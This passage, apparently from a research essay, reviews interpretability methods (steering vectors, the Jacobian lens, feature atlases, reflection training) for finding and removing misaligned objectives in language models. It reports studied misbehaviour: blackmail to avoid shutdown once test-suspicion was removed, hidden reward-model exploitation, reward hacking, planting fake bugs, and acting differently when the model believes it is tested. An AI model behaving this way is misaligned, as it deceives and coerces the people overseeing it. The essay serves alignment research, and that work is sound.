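Opus then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The edit only changed "reward" to "penalty", so the vector must have done more than make Opus more likely to repeat a word from the description.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as a change in what the model believes about its situation, which seems right. A model that wants a high score will choose even numbers if it thinks they earn points and odd numbers if it thinks even ones lose points. The edit reversed that belief but would have left any wish for a high score in place. Developers would need a different edit to make Opus obey the user whatever the reward. The original behaviour was fragile. Small changes to the prompt affected how often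 Opus gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment on Anthropic's public service.

The team also tried to edit a plan. Opus usually follows "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. In that description, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". With a strong enough vector, Opus stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were incoherent, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". This edit is also weaker evidence that the plan itself changed, because "mouse" was in the new description and the vector may simply have made that word more likely.

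Replacing the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus. The same replacement, made with an autoencoder for the layer where earlier work had located the plan, consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. An edit can therefore fail because it is made in the wrong place, even if the description is accurate.

### Reading words the model might say

The Jacobian lens is a cheaper tool that produces single words instead of sentences. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in July 2026. It estimates how a small change to an activation would affect what the model says, either immediately or later in the text. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one, the lens for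 that layer is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction is a Jacobian matrix, a table of how much each number in the later activation would change if each number in the earlier one changed slightly. The average covers many pairs of tokens in a thousand prompts. The model's own output step, $W_U$, then turns the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

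$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Here "norm" rescales the activation and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are the reading.

The average matters because a change to an activation can have different effects in different contexts. If it makes "rugby" more likely in one context and less likely by the same amount in another, the two effects cancel, leaving the activation's general tendency to make the model say a word. Each word also gets its own direction, which researchers can add, remove or exchange for another.

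Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives examples of swapping one concept for another. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears in the lens, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" while Claude reads a Spanish passage makes it say the language is French and name Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But if Claude only has to continue the passage, it still writes fluent Spanish despite the swap.

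Claude's practised ability to write Spanish didn't depend on the direction that the researchers changed. Gurnee and colleagues warn that practised misbehaviour might not either, so editing such a direction could leave the misbehaviour in place. The lens also finds only concepts that fit in a single token. It can show "reward", but not whether the model is aiming to get a reward, aiming to avoid losing one or processing text that mentions one.

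### What the lens found in misbehaving models

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on the reward-model sycophant. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the 25 highest-ranked words, whether the user asked for a banana bread recipe, the product of 17 and 23, or information about the model itself. We would expect signs of a standing objective to recur across unrelated requests like this, and neither word appeared in a model without the planted objective. But the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know the objective would have had to pick them out from words such as "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

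They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways. When it received an ordinary request for a program to check credit card numbers, the top words included "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". Anthropic says such words make the model's malicious goal evident, which seems too strong. The model was first trained on invented documents about cheating, and the words were already common after that stage, before reinforcement learning had taught it to cheat, so they may partly reflect what it had read. But reinforcement learning strengthened the signal and safety training weakened it, so the documents are probably not the whole explanation. The sycophant had also read documents about its biases, so in both cases a stronger test would be to remove the words' directions and check whether the misbehaviour stopped.

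### Removing the suspicion of a test

Gurnee and colleagues did remove words from Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a scenario designed to tempt it into blackmail. Claude is handling a company's email when it discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The researchers removed the directions for 28 words and fragments of this kind, then ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times:

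| | Unedited | Words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Like the odd-number edit, this changed what the model believed about its situation. In most of the edited runs it still refused, arguing that blackmail is wrong whatever happens to it. The edit helps an auditor find behaviour that the unedited test would have missed, but it doesn't correct that behaviour.

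Neel Nanda offers a more mundane explanation in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Nanda reproduced the main findings about the lens on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, but suspects this edit may simply have stopped Claude from writing certain words. A model that can't write "this is a test" can't use that thought in the rest of its reasoning.

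Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it didn't mention a test. There were about 52 such runs, and at the edited model's rate we would expect about four of them to include blackmail, which gives this view some support. Removing 28 unrelated words would also be a useful comparison, since a large enough edit might damage the model's judgement in general.

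### Suppressing a planted objective

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, came closer to removing an aim, although they had planted it themselves. They gave two open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, one of three objectives at a time: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion, or mentioning the Flying Spaghetti Monster in answers.

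To find these objectives, they first trained a sparse autoencoder on four other models at once, which gave them an "atlas" of shared features. They then fitted a linear map $D$ that predicts the new model's activation $h$ from the atlas features $z$, and looked at what was left over:

$$r = h - Dz$$

Concepts that all the models share should mostly end up in $Dz$, so $r$ should contain what is specific to the new model. A second sparse autoencoder split $r$ into features, and Wu and Che ranked these by how much more active they were in answers that expressed the objective than in control answers. The top feature matched the planted objective in both models. With an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the best matching feature in Mistral ranked 12th on average.

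Wu and Che then combined the directions of the top six features into one vector and subtracted it at every step while the model wrote. Before the edit, every answer to the test prompts expressed the planted objective. At a subtraction strength of 14, 58.8% still did; at 15, 5% did; and at 16, none did. Subtracting the vector only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at a strength of 64.

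A fall from 100% to zero doesn't show that the edit was a complete success, because the measure records only whether an answer expresses the objective, and a meaningless answer would also count as zero. The control answers never expressed the objective, so staying at zero doesn't show that they stayed useful. Wu and Che acknowledge that the edit can make answers generic, and they treat it as a diagnostic test rather than a finished repair.

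They also measured the effect on the same kind of prompts they had used to find the six features, so we don't know how well the edit would work on others. An auditor would need such prompts to start with, much as Beigi and colleagues needed examples of reward hacking to make their repairs.

Objectives like these are probably easy targets. Each concerns a single subject, so the training may well have left the kind of trace that Minder and colleagues found. Wu and Che got a weaker result on behaviour that they hadn't planted. Qwen2.5 declined to engage with every prompt in one set of political questions, and framed every answer in another set around law and order. Suppressing the relevant features lowered these rates to 64% and 42% respectively, and had essentially no effect on 100 unrelated prompts.

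### Training what the model would say if asked

An edit to activations works only while somebody is applying it, so developers who want a lasting change have to alter the model's weights. Gurnee and colleagues derived a way to do this from their account of the lens. If a model reasons silently using words it might say, then changing what it would say if someone asked should also change how it reasons when nobody does. They call the method *counterfactual reflection training* and tested it on Claude Haiku 4.5:

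1. They start Haiku on tasks drawn from a pool of ten thousand and interrupt it partway, sometimes after it has done something wrong.
2. They add a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Haiku writes a reflection with the help of 20 principles from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.
4. They delete the principles and train Haiku to write the reflection without them.

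The training never shows Haiku a better way to do the task itself, and nobody asks it to reflect during the later tests. One test uses 27 transcripts in which a coding agent has failed to find a bug, planted a fake one, and must now report its progress. The other gives the model 100 professional roles with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as exaggerating legal risks to bring in higher fees. A language model graded the answers from 0 for full disclosure to 1 for clear deception.

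After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" ranked higher in the lens before Haiku wrote anything. The researchers removed the directions for 176 such words in the first test and 63 in the second:

| Average dishonesty | Original Haiku | After training | Original, words removed | After training, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a fake bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
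| Deceptive role | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the first test, the trained model scored 0.18 lower than the original, but only 0.03 lower after the words were removed, so nearly all of the improvement depended on them. In the second test, the difference shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Removing the words made both models more deceptive, but most of the benefit of training remained.

The improvement carried over to tests without reflection, including professional roles that look quite unlike an interrupted coding task. None of the activation edits did as well. But both tests measure honesty, so they can't show whether the training made Haiku worse at its work or too ready to lecture people.

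Nanda admires the technique but thinks its success is weak evidence for the theory behind the lens, because other theories of how language models work could have suggested the same training. The removal experiment is stronger evidence, at least for the first test, because it links the improvement to particular directions.

### Training on reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, also trained a model on explanations of good behaviour, without using a lens to design the training. They wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from resorting to blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes in fictional tests. They compared several sets of training examples:

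| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Claude resists similar temptations | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Claude resists them and discusses its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice examples are surprisingly effective, given that Claude only talks in them and the user has to act. Their quality mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution more closely, and without that step the rate was 19%.

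The advice also helped in a broader automated assessment, where the model trained on it had the best overall score for misbehaviour. Training on temptations like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits, which fits Lindsey's remark that alignment training often generalises poorly. Such training can even leave developers worse off, because the tests no longer reveal a problem that they haven't fixed.

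Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was trained partly on scenarios similar to the blackmail test. Its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training. It also began to attempt blackmail when Gurnee and colleagues removed its suspicion of being tested. It may have partly learned how to behave in a kind of scenario it recognised.

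Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems. Training on both reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. However, Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models had not fully adopted Claude's character, because the models gave different answers when asked about Claude's beliefs and their own. Before this training, Sonnet 4 had also misbehaved more when a test gave the AI system a name other than Claude. So an aim that developers attach to one character may have less influence when the model is playing a different one.

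These improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, and the models continued to improve, but that training was itself meant to make them less harmful. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in an environment that encourages it. Similarly, Anthropic did not test whether the fixes its AI agents devised for ten known faults would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

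### Which edits needed a reading?

Kutasov and colleagues never recovered an objective from Sonnet 4. They considered several explanations for the blackmail and used training experiments to choose among them. The most likely explanation was a gap in the model's safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations and hardly covered tasks where the model uses tools. They then wrote down the character they wanted and taught it to the model. They could do this without knowing exactly what the model had been pursuing.

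Reflection training didn't require that knowledge either. Its principles came from the constitution, and the lens was useful mainly afterwards, for finding which directions the improvement depended on. That could still help developers. If they had found through the lens that the improvement depended on words such as "test" and "grader", they would have had good reason to doubt that it would last outside the laboratory.

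The edits to activations made more direct use of readings, but simpler methods could probably have achieved some of the same results. Changing the line of code in the prompt would presumably have changed Opus's belief about the reward more reliably than steering did. An earlier steering vector for evaluation awareness had already exposed misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5 without the lens. Wu and Che chose their features by comparing two sets of answers, so the edit would have worked the same way if nobody had read the features' labels.

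The reward-model sycophant would allow a harder test. Auditors who didn't know the model's objective could read it from the activations, edit what they found, and return the model to the researchers who trained it. If the model then stopped exploiting biases the auditors had never discovered, and still wrote good recipes and code after further training, reading the objective would have allowed a repair that fixing known habits one by one could not.
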